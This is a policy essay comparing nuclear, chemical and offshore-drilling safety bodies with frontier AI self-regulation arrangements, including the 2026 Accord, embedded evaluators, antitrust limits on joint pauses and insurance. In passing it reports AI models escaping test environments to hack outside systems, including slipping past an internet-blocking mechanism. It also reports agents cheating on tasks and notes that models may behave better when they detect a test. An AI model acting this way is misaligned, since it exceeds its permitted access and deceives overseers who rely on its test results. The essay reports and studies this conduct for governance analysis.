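API's board approved the Center for Offshore Safety in March 2011, according to SourceWatch's *Center for offshore safety*, two months after the commission said API should not be in charge. According to McIntyre's (2011) *A New Oil Industry Safety Group Controlled By The Oil Industry*, API had its standards and certification arm run the Center. That arm has separate funding and undergoes outside audits. This put some distance between the Center and API's lobbyists, but they still belonged to the same organisation. The Center's first executive director had spent 40 years at Shell.

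Federal rules require every offshore operator to run a safety management system and have independent auditors check it, but in August 2026 they still stated that operators need not belong to the Center (eCFR, *Safety and Environmental Management Systems (SEMS)*). The Center influences non-members mainly through its official role of approving the audit firms. There were five such firms in 2022, according to *Safety first, safety always*, an article by an API employee (Winter, 2022).

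Members can also earn a certificate if they run a system that meets API's standard, undergo an audit by an approved firm and fix any problems that require correction (API, 2023). Like Responsible Care's certification, this focuses on a company's procedures and gives no grade.

The Center also collects accident data, circulates one-page reports on mishaps, writes guidance and holds an annual forum. These services are useful, especially to a company that lags because it lacks knowledge. But Winter's account mentions no grades, no ranking of members and no penalties. Even expulsion would be a mild punishment. Since 2021, API members have been able to join without paying extra, and other companies pay $5,000 a year, a tiny fraction of INPO's dues.

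In 2016 the National Academies recommended making the Center independent of API and requiring every organisation in the offshore industry to join. Neither seems to have happened. Bud's Offshore Energy, a blog on offshore safety, was still calling for both changes in its review of the Center's report on 2024.

The government has also moved away from the commission's idea of a separate safety authority. By August 2026 it had merged the offshore safety regulator with the agency that leases the seabed to oil companies, according to MMA's *2020 2025 Performance Measures Data Table* (2026). (MMA is the combined agency.)

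### Has drilling become safer?

Former members of the commission thought so, at least at first. They gave the industry a C+ in an early report card, according to Scientific American's *Government and Industry Get So-So Grades on Oil Spill Prevention Efforts*, and later raised it to a B-. Efstathiou, in *Panel Report Card*, reports that they considered drilling safer than before the spill. But these grades covered everything the industry had done, including new equipment for capping damaged wells.

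The government's accident figures, compiled by the National Academies, improved for several years and then worsened on some measures. The table shows every second year. A loss of well control is an uncontrolled flow of oil or gas out of a well or into the surrounding rock.

| Year | Losses of well control | Fires | Gas releases | Injuries | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 3 | 144 | 26 | 239 | 4 |
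| 2011 | 5 | 106 | 16 | 249 | 3 |
| 2013 | 9 | 109 | 22 | 310 | 3 |
| 2015 | 3 | 92 | 14 | 290 | 1 |
| 2017 | 0 | 71 | 9 | 154 | 1 |
| 2019 | 2 | 84 | 20 | 222 | 6 |
| 2021 | 4 | 117 | 44 | 164 | 2 |

Losses of well control are the most relevant, since the Deepwater Horizon disaster began with one. There were fewer in 2021 than in 2013, but companies were also drilling much less, and the rate per hour worked was almost twice as high. The rise in fires may be less serious than it looks, because the regulator attributed it partly to small, controlled fires and to clearer rules on what companies had to report.

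None of these figures can show what the Center achieved, because it started at about the same time as the new federal rule on safety management systems, which applied to members and non-members alike. The numbers are also small, so a few accidents more or less can change the trend.

The Center's reports are more encouraging, but they leave out many companies. The first listed no deaths and no losses of well control in the deepwater Gulf in 2013, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *COS report finds US offshore operations safer, can improve* (2015). The government recorded three deaths and nine losses of well control across all American waters in the 2013 financial year. Some of the additional incidents presumably happened in shallow water or at companies that had not joined the Center.

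By 2024 members accounted for 78% of offshore activity. The non-members included Transocean, which had operated the Deepwater Horizon, and Cox, which had by far the most safety violations that year, according to Bud's Offshore Energy. The Center's reports included only three of the 12 work-related deaths between 2020 and 2024. Part of the gap is explained by a helicopter crash on a non-member's platform, which killed four of the 12, but the Center also missed a death in 2024 during work for one of its own members.

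The Center does sometimes have evidence that an operator is lagging behind. In 2021 its operators completed an average of 89% of their planned maintenance, inspection and testing of critical equipment, but the worst completed only 72%, according to the National Academies. INPO would give a nuclear plant with a similar record a poor grade, and the other chief executives would hear about it. The Center published the range without naming the worst operator, so outsiders could not put pressure on that company.

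### Ellis's explanation, and a simpler one

In 2015 Ellis gave a lecture that asked why INPO works and why other industries can't replicate it. He listed five reasons for its success, much as he had for the commission:

- Chief executives take part personally.
- INPO works on nuclear safety and nothing else.
- The industry supports it with staff and expertise.
- It holds members accountable through tough assessments, grades, peer pressure and insurance rates.
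- It is independent of its members, its board and the regulator.

The Center has a fair amount of industry support and works only on safety, although its parent organisation lobbies. It is weakest on accountability and independence.

Ellis attributed the difficulty of copying INPO to differences between industries. Nuclear utilities served separate regions and competed less, used almost the same technology and had no trade secrets to protect. A single event had also transformed their industry, but that does little to explain the difficulty in oil, which had just been through Deepwater Horizon.

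Secrecy and competition are better explanations, but they are incomplete. Every offshore operator already has to let outside auditors examine its safety system, whatever secrets it has. The Center could have used its own staff for inspections, or graded companies on the audits, without showing one company's technology to another. Competition also doesn't explain why a company with a bad record can stay out.

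The lack of serious consequences for companies that stay out or perform badly best explains the difference. Another of Ellis's slides lists an "ultimatum" of mandatory membership among the details of how INPO really works. Nuclear utilities faced such an ultimatum in practice because of their insurance. The government could have given drillers a similar one through their leases, but didn't.

The main rival explanation is that API controlled the Center, since Responsible Care was also lenient when a trade association ran it. But independence alone would not have brought Cox or Transocean into the Center. An independent institute would still have needed the government, insurers or customers to make membership worth keeping.

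The Center lacked several of INPO's advantages at once, including a small membership and similar technology, so nobody can tell from this case alone how much each one mattered. The evidence that the Center has less power than INPO is also stronger than the evidence that drilling is more dangerous as a result. If the government made leases conditional on membership while API stayed in charge, it would be easier to judge whether the lack of an ultimatum or the lack of independence had been the bigger problem.

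## What frontier AI companies have agreed to, and what happens to those that fall behind

Frontier AI companies have no equivalent of INPO, but they have several looser arrangements, most dating from September 2026 or later. State laws such as California's SB 53 place separate duties on some of these companies.

| Arrangement | Who takes part | What they agree to | Who checks | Penalty for falling short |
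|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum (2023) | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | Sharing warnings and developing good practice | No published checks | None published |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence (September 2026) | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | Safety controls, audits and oversight by directors | Each company's own team, auditor and directors | None |
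| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic (October 2026) | Six people from METR | Access like an employee's | METR | A critical public report |
| Embedded evaluators at OpenAI (November 2026) | Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR, Transluce | Access within an agreed scope | The four organisations | A critical public report |
| Anthropic's own promises (November 2026) | Anthropic | Delays to some training, releases and research | Mainly Anthropic | Damage to its reputation |

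(xAI, which makes the Grok models, has been part of SpaceX since February 2026 and also goes by the name SpaceXAI.)

### A forum for sharing warnings

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. According to the founders' announcement, a member must develop and deploy frontier models, show a strong commitment to making them safe and be willing to contribute to the Forum's work. The announcement did not define a strong commitment, so the Forum has a lot of freedom to decide who qualifies.

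If that condition is interpreted strictly, laggards would be kept out and the members would have no influence over them. Interpreting it loosely would let laggards in and help them look responsible. INPO could avoid this choice because even careless utilities needed membership to insure their reactors.

Several important developers are outside the Forum, including xAI, Nvidia (which builds models as well as chips), the French company Mistral, and Chinese companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot. A serious accident at any of them could lead to public alarm and new laws that would affect the Forum's members too.

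The Frontier Model Forum's most concrete achievement is an agreement its members signed in March 2025 to share three kinds of information. The Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists them: weaknesses in models, such as prompts that get round a model's safeguards (jailbreaks); attempts by outsiders to break into models or manipulate them; and abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping somebody make a biological weapon.

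In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had shared information of all three kinds, including collections of jailbreaks. The Forum had also used the agreement to write guidance and build test data on questions that could come from either a legitimate researcher or an attacker. The update didn't give the number of warnings or an example of one that had prevented harm, so outsiders can tell that companies are using the system but not how much safer it has made them.

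Such warnings can be valuable, as the one that never reached Three Mile Island suggests. INPO checks that its members act on its most important recommendations, but the Forum's agreement is voluntary, and neither of the Forum's accounts of it mentions a duty to act on a warning. A member could apparently read the others' warnings, send none of its own and leave the flaws they describe in its own models.

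The Forum plans to try sharing information with frontier companies that are not members. This would help a company that lags because it hasn't heard about a danger. But it would also give outsiders one of the main benefits of membership without joining, which would make the threat of exclusion even weaker.

### The White House Accord

In the summer of 2026, several companies admitted that their models had entered computer systems they were not supposed to reach. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists four cases in which Anthropic's Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and got into other organisations' systems, as well as incidents during testing at Meta and OpenAI. OpenAI also confirmed that its agents had accessed websites of the Department of Commerce and the financial regulator, the SEC (Görgen, 2026, *The AI "owners"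 are in and out of control*).

On 29 September President Trump and leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general.) The text contains four commitments, which webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) sets out:

1. Each company will have controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and in use. These cover cyber, biological and chemical threats. The company will also ensure that its models don't hack into systems or access them in unintended ways.
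2. An internal team will make sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator will assess whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the company's directors will receive reports from all these people and ensure that the company fixes what they find.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards. They wrote that it may eventually make sense to turn the four steps into law, but that they were committed to the steps regardless.

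The Accord sets no penalty for a company that breaks its commitments, and it appoints no one to check for violations. Görgen points out that no public authority will receive the auditors' reports or be able to impose sanctions. Human Resources Director's *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (2026) notes that the Accord isn't legally binding and names no auditors. Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that he also said the White House was considering a ten-person committee on AI safety. The Accord gives no such committee a role.

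The Accord also gives the companies no power over one another. It rests on the principle that every company is responsible for its own technology, whereas the nuclear utilities founded INPO on almost the opposite principle, that each had a stake in how the others ran their plants. Under the Accord, Google has no right to see the results of Meta's audit, and a company that learns of a rival's poor results has no procedure for acting on them.

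The commitment on directors may be the most useful. At Peach Bottom, the top managers left only after INPO wrote to the directors. A committee that routinely receives the auditors' reports would hear about trouble much sooner. But Peach Bottom's directors also had a closed plant to worry about, and an AI company's directors may see little reason to act while the business is growing. They may also lack the power to act. Mark Zuckerberg, for example, controls a majority of the votes at Meta, so its directors would struggle to remove him.

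Internal teams can have the same trouble being heard. According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), the New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI's executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before its models began hacking outside systems. If that is right, OpenAI had people who could see the danger but nobody who could make the executives listen.

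The audits' weakness is that each company can decide what they involve. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that the Accord doesn't say who is qualified to do them, what counts as independent or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could hire the firm that helped design its controls, or leave its biggest risks out of the audit, and still keep its promise. Two companies could both pass audits of very different quality. These gaps are real, though Desai runs a firm that sells such audits and would presumably benefit from stricter rules about who can do them.

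In this respect the Accord requires less than Responsible Care, which has had approved audit firms and a common specification since 2005. A similar system could develop for AI. A startup called AIUC has published a standard for auditing AI systems and now offers certification jointly with the professional body for American accountants, with new technical tests every three months. The Accord doesn't require companies to use this standard or any other.

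Deutscher reports that the companies had already adopted several of the practices in the Accord. Signing it therefore required little extra of them, much as Responsible Care required less extra of its members once the law covered most of it. Existing controls had also failed at least once, when an OpenAI model got past a mechanism meant to keep it off the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An audit might have found that weakness, but only if it covered that mechanism.

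### Should the companies police themselves?

Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, objects in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (2026) that the Accord leaves companies free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Even an honest company under pressure to release a model has a reason to choose a narrower audit and interpret the results generously, and a company that resists this pressure has no assurance that its rivals are equally careful.

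The Trump administration sees self-regulation as an advantage. Its AI adviser, David Sacks, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, and the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed the Accord but told reporters it was only "a start".

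INPO's history gives Amodei's view some support. INPO also required little of its members at first. The regular meetings of the Accord's signatories could develop in the same way, and six companies are few enough for their leaders to embarrass one another. But INPO developed with the backing of a regulator that could close reactors. The president has said the AI companies should police themselves, so a company that resists stricter standards has less to fear. The reference to future laws is still a threat, but a vague one.

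### Evaluators inside the companies

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, has six people working at Anthropic with access like an employee's. Anthropic announced the arrangement in *An update on independent evaluators* in October 2026 and compared the six evaluators to the examiners regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can insist on narrow redactions. It gives its other outside evaluators less access and less freedom to publish.

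OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. OpenAI has agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes its findings independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed. A delay matters more in AI than in nuclear power, where a plant runs for decades. If a report on a model comes out three months late, the company may already have released the model and be training its successor.

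These evaluators should be harder to mislead than an auditor who visits once a year. But the NRC's resident inspectors at Peach Bottom did not expose the sleeping operators, so working on site does not guarantee that evaluators will find problems. It probably matters more whether they see ordinary work, as the outside engineers at Peach Bottom did, and whether that includes conversations managers would prefer to keep private.

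Those engineers could also turn to the NRC, which had the power to close the plant. An evaluator at an AI company can publish a report if the company ignores their warnings. The report may embarrass the company in front of customers, recruits and politicians, but the evaluator can't stop the company from training or releasing a model.

The right to publish is still a big difference from INPO. It may make an Anthropic engineer less candid with METR, a risk INPO's secrecy is meant to avoid. But INPO's assessments can have an effect without being published, because a plant's peers, insurer and regulator can still learn of them. An embedded evaluator's private report would reach only the company, and would achieve nothing if the company ignored it.

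METR works at both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it may be better placed than anyone else to compare two frontier companies from the inside, but confidentiality could limit what it says about the differences. It also needs the companies' cooperation. Anthropic made its commitment voluntarily, so it could presumably end the arrangement, and a company with more to hide has less reason to agree to such an arrangement in the first place.

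### What Anthropic promises, and what it wants from the law

The idea for Anthropic's evaluators came from *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay Amodei published in September. It proposed that companies take in embedded evaluators, that democratic governments work with the industry to control the pace of AI, and that the United States seek to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its controls on chip exports. Anthropic committed to the first proposal without waiting for anyone else.

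In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) announced further restrictions on Anthropic. To improve security and alignment, the company had delayed pretraining its next model (the long first stage of building it) by at least six weeks, to January. It would not make new frontier models generally available until it had improved its filters against misuse. As an experiment, it would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making AI more capable. Amodei hopes to make such steps more formal, but for now Anthropic can change its mind.

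The essay also outlines a law that would apply to every frontier developer. Companies would have to assess their risks, submit to outside testing and accept embedded evaluators. The government could block risky training, and a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause, mainly because authoritarian countries might build powerful AI first and because people would lose the benefits.

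The proposed legal wait is about four to six times as long as the one Anthropic has adopted voluntarily, though the legal one would apply only after a large jump in ability. The economics of free-riding would predict a difference like this, because a company loses ground to its rivals if it waits alone but not if they all wait.

Anthropic's training delay shows how little one company can achieve by acting alone. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay of six weeks or more would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The estimate is uncertain because it comes from a model of the future. But other companies would plausibly keep going, and Anthropic would plausibly make up some of the lost time because its smaller-scale research continues.

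Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", according to the Axios article *AI leaders beg*. Regulatory capture is when companies shape regulation to serve themselves, for example by supporting rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow. It is reasonable to suspect this of any large company that asks for regulation. But the proposals would also restrict Anthropic, and anyone who doesn't trust AI companies to write their own laws has at least as much reason to distrust self-regulation.

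### Can a good example pull rivals upward?

Amodei has another answer to the free-rider problem, which he calls the "Race to the Top". Other companies can copy the safety techniques that Anthropic publishes, and may feel they have to match its practices to attract good staff. When recruits say they chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that once a few have done so, those companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice. He says customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

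Unlike the embarrassment that INPO relies on, losing a skilled researcher to a rival harms a company even if its chief executive is shameless, so recruitment could act as a sanction without anyone organising it. Responsible Care probably did little to attract or keep staff, since many of the chemical industry's own employees did not know what it was.

The events of autumn 2026 partly fit Amodei's account. OpenAI announced its embedded evaluators about a month after Anthropic did, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk all backed the September call for a slowdown. But OpenAI had other reasons to let evaluators in, since it had just promised outside assessments in the Accord and was facing questions about its models' hacking. Publicly supporting a slowdown is also much easier than slowing down. The evidence would be stronger if a company with a weaker safety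 record and no recent scandal adopted a practice that cost it money.

The essay doesn't name a practice that spread this way or a company that adopted one, and the chief executive of Anthropic has an obvious interest in believing that the company's existence makes its rivals safer. Even if the effect is strong, it can only work on practices that recruits can see and care about, and a company can hire people who don't care. A researcher can easily find out whether a company has embedded evaluators, but not how thoroughly it investigates a strange test result.

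Amodei also acknowledges that the strategy works best for the leading company, but that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. If Anthropic slows down alone, it may lose some of the influence that was supposed to get other companies to follow.

### Can anyone tell who is behind?

Putting any pressure on laggards requires knowing who they are. In early December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes public figures on how often AI agents cheat on their tasks. It used 25 scenarios, and the results varied greatly.

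| Model | Company | Share of runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

OpenAI's model cheated in about one in 125 runs, and the worse of Google's two models in about five in eight. How the companies rank depends on which of their models is counted. Google comes third and xAI last if each company in the table is judged by its best model, but Google comes last if each is judged by its worst. The average cheating rate of the two Google models is 35.4%, but this means little without knowing how much people use each of them.

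Ranking products could still be useful. INPO grades individual plants, so a utility with nine good plants still has to answer for a bad tenth. Other companies could likewise ask Google why it offers a model that cheats so often. Google might reply that Gemini 3.8 Flash is from an older generation and that it has made progress with Gemini 4 Neon. That would be a fair answer if customers were moving to the newer model, but not if they kept using the old one because it was cheap.

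The bigger limitation is that a company could have a very honest model and still protect it badly from thieves or ignore its own safety team. A model may also behave better when it detects a test. Good figures can hide serious trouble, as they did at Davis-Besse, so somebody also has to watch people at work and question managers. Embedded evaluators could do this, but only at AI companies that let them in.

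Counting accidents isn't a reliable way to find laggards either. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI appear on Mascellino's list because they disclosed their incidents. The other three signatories of the Accord may have had no incidents, or may have failed to notice or report them. Fuller reporting may likewise have made members of Responsible Care seem to pollute more than they did. Ranking companies by their voluntary disclosures would penalize the most open ones and encourage the others not to report incidents.

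Suppose the evidence did improve and everyone agreed that one company was well behind. The other signatories of the Accord could raise the matter at a meeting, as far as antitrust law allowed. Customers and recruits might go elsewhere, and the Forum could presumably refuse to admit the company or ask it to leave. But if the company was still making money and its leaders didn't mind the criticism, these arrangements would not let anyone inspect it against its will, raise its insurance premiums or stop it from releasing its next model.

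## Which conditions hold for frontier AI

AI companies share some of the six advantages that helped INPO control its members in nuclear power, but perhaps not the ones that matter most. An accident at one plant damaged every utility. The utilities were few and similar, and they barely competed. People who did the same job elsewhere could inspect and grade a plant. A lagging utility could not escape punishment by resigning from INPO, and a regulator could close a plant whose owner would not listen.

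*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons about AI from nuclear technology. Many of these works are about weapons. Critics of such comparisons object that AI has far more uses than nuclear technology, is harder to detect and develops faster. Hatz replies that it is also useful to learn why a nuclear policy would fail for AI.

### Hostages who might profit

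Three Mile Island led the NRC to stop licensing reactors for a time. Bhopal hurt the chemical industry's reputation for years, but its share prices for only weeks. Deepwater Horizon left other companies' rigs idle.

In October 2026 Bhardwaj argued in *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* that the largest AI companies are hostages of one another too, and increasingly know it. Bhardwaj reasons that if one company pushes ahead recklessly, others may feel they have to follow, and that the whole industry could suffer if an AI system shuts down an electricity grid or causes mass misdiagnosis in a health system. As an early warning, Bhardwaj mentions a rogue AI that hacked a government healthcare website in Australia.

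The first reason describes a race, which is not what Rees meant by hostages. A utility that skimped on safety in the 1970s took no customers from careful utilities, so competition did not push them to skimp too. In a race, a rival's recklessness hurts a careful company even if no accident happens. The careful company then has a reason to restrain its rival, but it can more easily copy what the rival does.

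The second reason is closer to the nuclear case, except that AI customers can switch suppliers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one company has $30 billion of a $100 billion market and loses half its customers to rivals after an accident. The rivals' sales rise from $70 billion to $85 billion. Public alarm would have to shrink the whole market by about 18% before the rivals ended up worse off. No utility could have profited this way from Three Mile Island, because a household in Pennsylvania could not switch to a utility in Florida.

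Whether an accident helps or hurts a company's rivals probably depends on who is harmed. Trout distinguishes accidents that harm a product's own users from those that harm other people. If a chatbot invents facts, its users notice and may try a competitor, so companies have a commercial reason to fix the problem. If a model helps someone attack a city's water supply, the model's other customers may have no complaint, but legislators may restrict every company that sells something similar, which would make the companies hostages of each other. After Fukushima, Japan shut down nearly all its reactors for several years, regardless of who owned them.

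Governments might also protect the industry instead of punishing it. Trout points out that administrations of both parties increasingly see AI as critical to national security and the economy, and that a crackdown becomes less likely as a rescue becomes more likely. The events of 2026 fit this so far. After several companies' models broke into other organisations' systems, the White House responded with an Accord that contains no penalties. But those incidents did limited damage, so they are weak evidence of how the government would react to an accident that killed people.

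Companies that share a reputation may protect it by hiding problems instead of fixing them. The owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, and the case began to reveal embarrassing facts about both companies. According to Trout, they abruptly settled under pressure from other reactor owners, who wanted to avoid more bad publicity. AI companies that feared for their industry's reputation could likewise find it easier to help a company with weak safety practices hide its problems than to make it improve.

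### Few companies, but not all within reach

INPO has 22 members with broadly similar plants. Responsible Care had about 180 members making very different products, and offshore drilling in the Gulf involved about 75 operators and more than 1,000 contractors.

By this measure AI looks more like nuclear power. Only six companies signed the Accord, and the leading ones build large language models in such similar ways that an engineer from one would understand most of the work at another. Their finances differ more. Trout (2025) thought that Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta could each pay an unexpected $20 billion bill, but that it might bankrupt many startups, which therefore have less to lose from a disaster.

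Having few developers also reduces the risk that a well-meaning company releases a dangerous model by mistake. Suppose every developer wants to avoid harm, but each has a 5% chance of wrongly deciding that a particular kind of dangerous model is safe to release. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is about 26% with six developers and 64% with 20. Philosophers call this problem the unilateralist's curse. This is a good reason to let other companies see the evidence before a release, even if nobody is a free-rider.

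But the six signatories are not the whole frontier, since Mistral and the leading Chinese developers belong to neither the Accord nor the Forum. Foreign AI companies can take customers from American ones, so an American body that slowed its members down might help the companies it had no power over. The nuclear industry had foreign laggards too, but a badly run Soviet reactor did not take customers from American utilities.

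Chinese companies would have little reason to accept such a body's authority. Hatz describes how, after the Second World War, the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous nuclear work under international control. The Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance and rejected it. One study in Hatz's review concludes that a country won't see an arrangement as fair if it locks in a rival's technological lead. China could make the same objection to an inspectorate run by the leading American AI companies.

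Open-weight models are harder still to control. Their developers publish the numerical values that make a model work, so anyone with enough computing power can download it, remove its safeguards and run it. INPO can keep returning to a bad plant until its owner repairs it, but expelling an open-weight developer from an industry body would not affect the copies already in circulation.

An American body could try to work through the companies that run models for customers. *Beyond Training* (2026) concludes that voluntary commitments by these companies set a minimum standard only for those that sign up, and cannot be relied on to verify what everyone does. A hosting company might refuse to run an open-weight model that had failed a safety test, but the customer could switch to another host or buy the hardware. The law could require every American host to refuse, which would reach many business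 users but not people abroad.

### Rivals who can't easily agree to slow down

Utilities mostly served separate regions, whereas chemical makers and oil companies competed with some of their fellow members. Frontier AI companies compete for the same customers and researchers, and release dates matter a great deal to them.

Money may not be AI companies' main motive. Trout notes that several of their leaders talk as if the race to build AI will shape humanity's future. Trout guesses that Sam Altman and Elon Musk would not act very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash for accidents. If that is right, a penalty large enough to deter a utility might not deter an AI company.

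Competing AI companies can still cooperate in some ways. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists several, such as testing each other's models, reporting near misses and pooling computing power for safety research. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025. But *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) notes that they used models already on sale, possibly because they feared that sharing unreleased ones would attract regulators' attention.

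That fear comes from antitrust law, which stops competitors from agreeing not to compete. The main American statute, the Sherman Act, bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits, but they treat a few kinds, including deals to limit output, as illegal whatever the justification. A joint pause in AI development might fall into this category because competitors would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products, as Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*.

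Alaga and Schuett propose that evaluators test models for dangerous abilities. If a model fails, its developer would pause work on it and tell the other developers, who would pause work on similar models. Everyone would resume once the danger is under control. The legal risk is small if each company decides on its own to stop, because there is no agreement, but much greater if they all sign a contract. Separate contracts between each company and the same auditor would be easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still keep another company's product off the market.

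The features that would make a pause work therefore carry the most legal risk, because a duty to notify, a way to verify that others have stopped and a penalty for cheating all help prove that an agreement exists. Safety may not be a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an association of engineers had banned its members from bidding against each other on price, and argued that competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected this argument. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic about AI, because a catastrophe would hurt people who had nothing to do with the sale, but a company's lawyers could hardly rely on that.

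An industry body that only inspected and graded its members would face less antitrust risk, since it would not limit what they sold. The risk would rise if it punished them. For example, an agreement among members to stop selling computing power to a company they had expelled would look much like a boycott. INPO faced less risk because its members had little competition to restrict.

On 18 September 2026, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They hope to represent paying subscribers nationwide (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They allege that the companies agreed to slow AI development, which would make subscriptions less valuable. Their main evidence is Amodei's essay of 12 September and supportive public replies from Altman, Musk and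 Hassabis the same day. They also cite a July statement in which senior employees of several companies acknowledged "intense competitive pressure" against slowing down alone.

The subscribers accept that any company may slow down on its own, and that the companies may ask the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption. Their case looks difficult, since people who say publicly that a slowdown would be wise have not necessarily agreed to carry one out. But a few supportive remarks led to a lawsuit within six days. A company that loses an antitrust case can owe three times the damage it caused, so even a weak case may discourage rival companies from cooperating.

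Amodei's essay asked the government for a narrow waiver for certain conversations about safety. Altman replied that the companies did not need to wait for one, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Altman may be right about sharing test methods or warnings, but it seems wiser for the companies to wait for a waiver before agreeing on joint penalties.

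Felstead suggests several changes to the law:

- Congress could amend the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which already protects some joint research by limiting damages and making courts weigh its benefits. The act excludes agreements to restrict output, so Congress would have to add a narrow, temporary exception for specific dangers.
- Congress could exempt the sharing of information about AI risks, as it did for cyber threats in 2015.
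- The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could publish new guidance on cooperation between competitors. They withdrew the old guidance in December 2024.
- Companies could ask the Justice Department for its opinion of a particular plan before starting.

The last two would be quicker because they don't need Congress, but they would protect companies less. Federal officials can say what they intend to prosecute, but state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can still sue. An exemption for sharing information would help the Forum circulate warnings but wouldn't help a body that wanted to impose penalties. The most complete solution Felstead describes is a law that requires companies to stop work when a model crosses a danger threshold. Companies obeying that law would not be conspiring, but the government would then be doing the job that self-regulation was supposed to do.

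### What could inspectors grade?

INPO gives each plant a grade, while the auditors of chemical and offshore companies mostly check procedures and give none.

An AI inspectorate would first have to decide what to measure. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) compares AI with medical trials and aviation, and finds that people disagree more about what an AI evaluation should measure than about what makes an aircraft airworthy. AI also changes so quickly that what a pre-release audit must examine keeps changing. INPO's two-year inspection cycle would be far too slow for models that a company replaces within months.

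These problems are less serious if inspectors grade the company as well as its models. INPO's teams question a plant's managers, and AI inspectors could similarly ask whether a company has acted on warnings from its competitors, whether its safety staff can delay a release and have ever done so, and whether anybody finds out why a test gave a strange result. The answers would remain useful after the company replaced its model, and inspectors could compare them across companies without agreeing on a perfect test of how dangerous a model is.

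Finding the inspectors would be harder. Trout suggests that AI companies could lend engineers to a shared insurer, much as utilities lend staff to INPO. A Google engineer who spent two weeks inside Anthropic would learn about safety, but might also learn how Anthropic trains its models. Hatz describes a similar problem in Ding's research on American nuclear cooperation with Russia and China, which found that sharing complex safety technology takes a lot of trust because each side risks exposing sensitive information.

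Independent evaluators such as METR are a partial solution, and some already work inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They have no rival product that could benefit from what they learn, and an industry body could pay them to inspect every member to the same standard. They would have less recent experience of building frontier models than an engineer borrowed from another company, but they might be more willing to question the kind of shared belief that led people to miss the danger at Davis-Besse.

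Peers or independent experts could inspect AI companies reasonably well and could already give them rough grades. INPO did not start grading plants until 1983 at the earliest, so a new body would not need a perfect grading scale in its first year. It would need access to every company, but the companies with the most to hide can currently refuse.

### Making a laggard pay

A utility that leaves INPO has trouble insuring its reactors, but a chemical company can leave its association and carry on as before. Oil companies can also operate without ever joining the Center for Offshore Safety, and AI companies can currently do the same without joining any industry safety body.

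Trout proposes insurance as the answer. (Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which insures AI, but the company did not fund the research.) Insurance reduces accidents only if the insurer's efforts to prevent them outweigh the carelessness that cover encourages. According to Trout, this is most likely when a few large customers buy very large policies against disasters. If one claim could bankrupt an insurer, it has to act before an accident happens instead of waiting to learn from one. Studies of pollution insurance fit this pattern. Cover for small, frequent leaks sometimes seems to have made companies more careless, while cover for disasters such as oil spills seems to have made them more careful.

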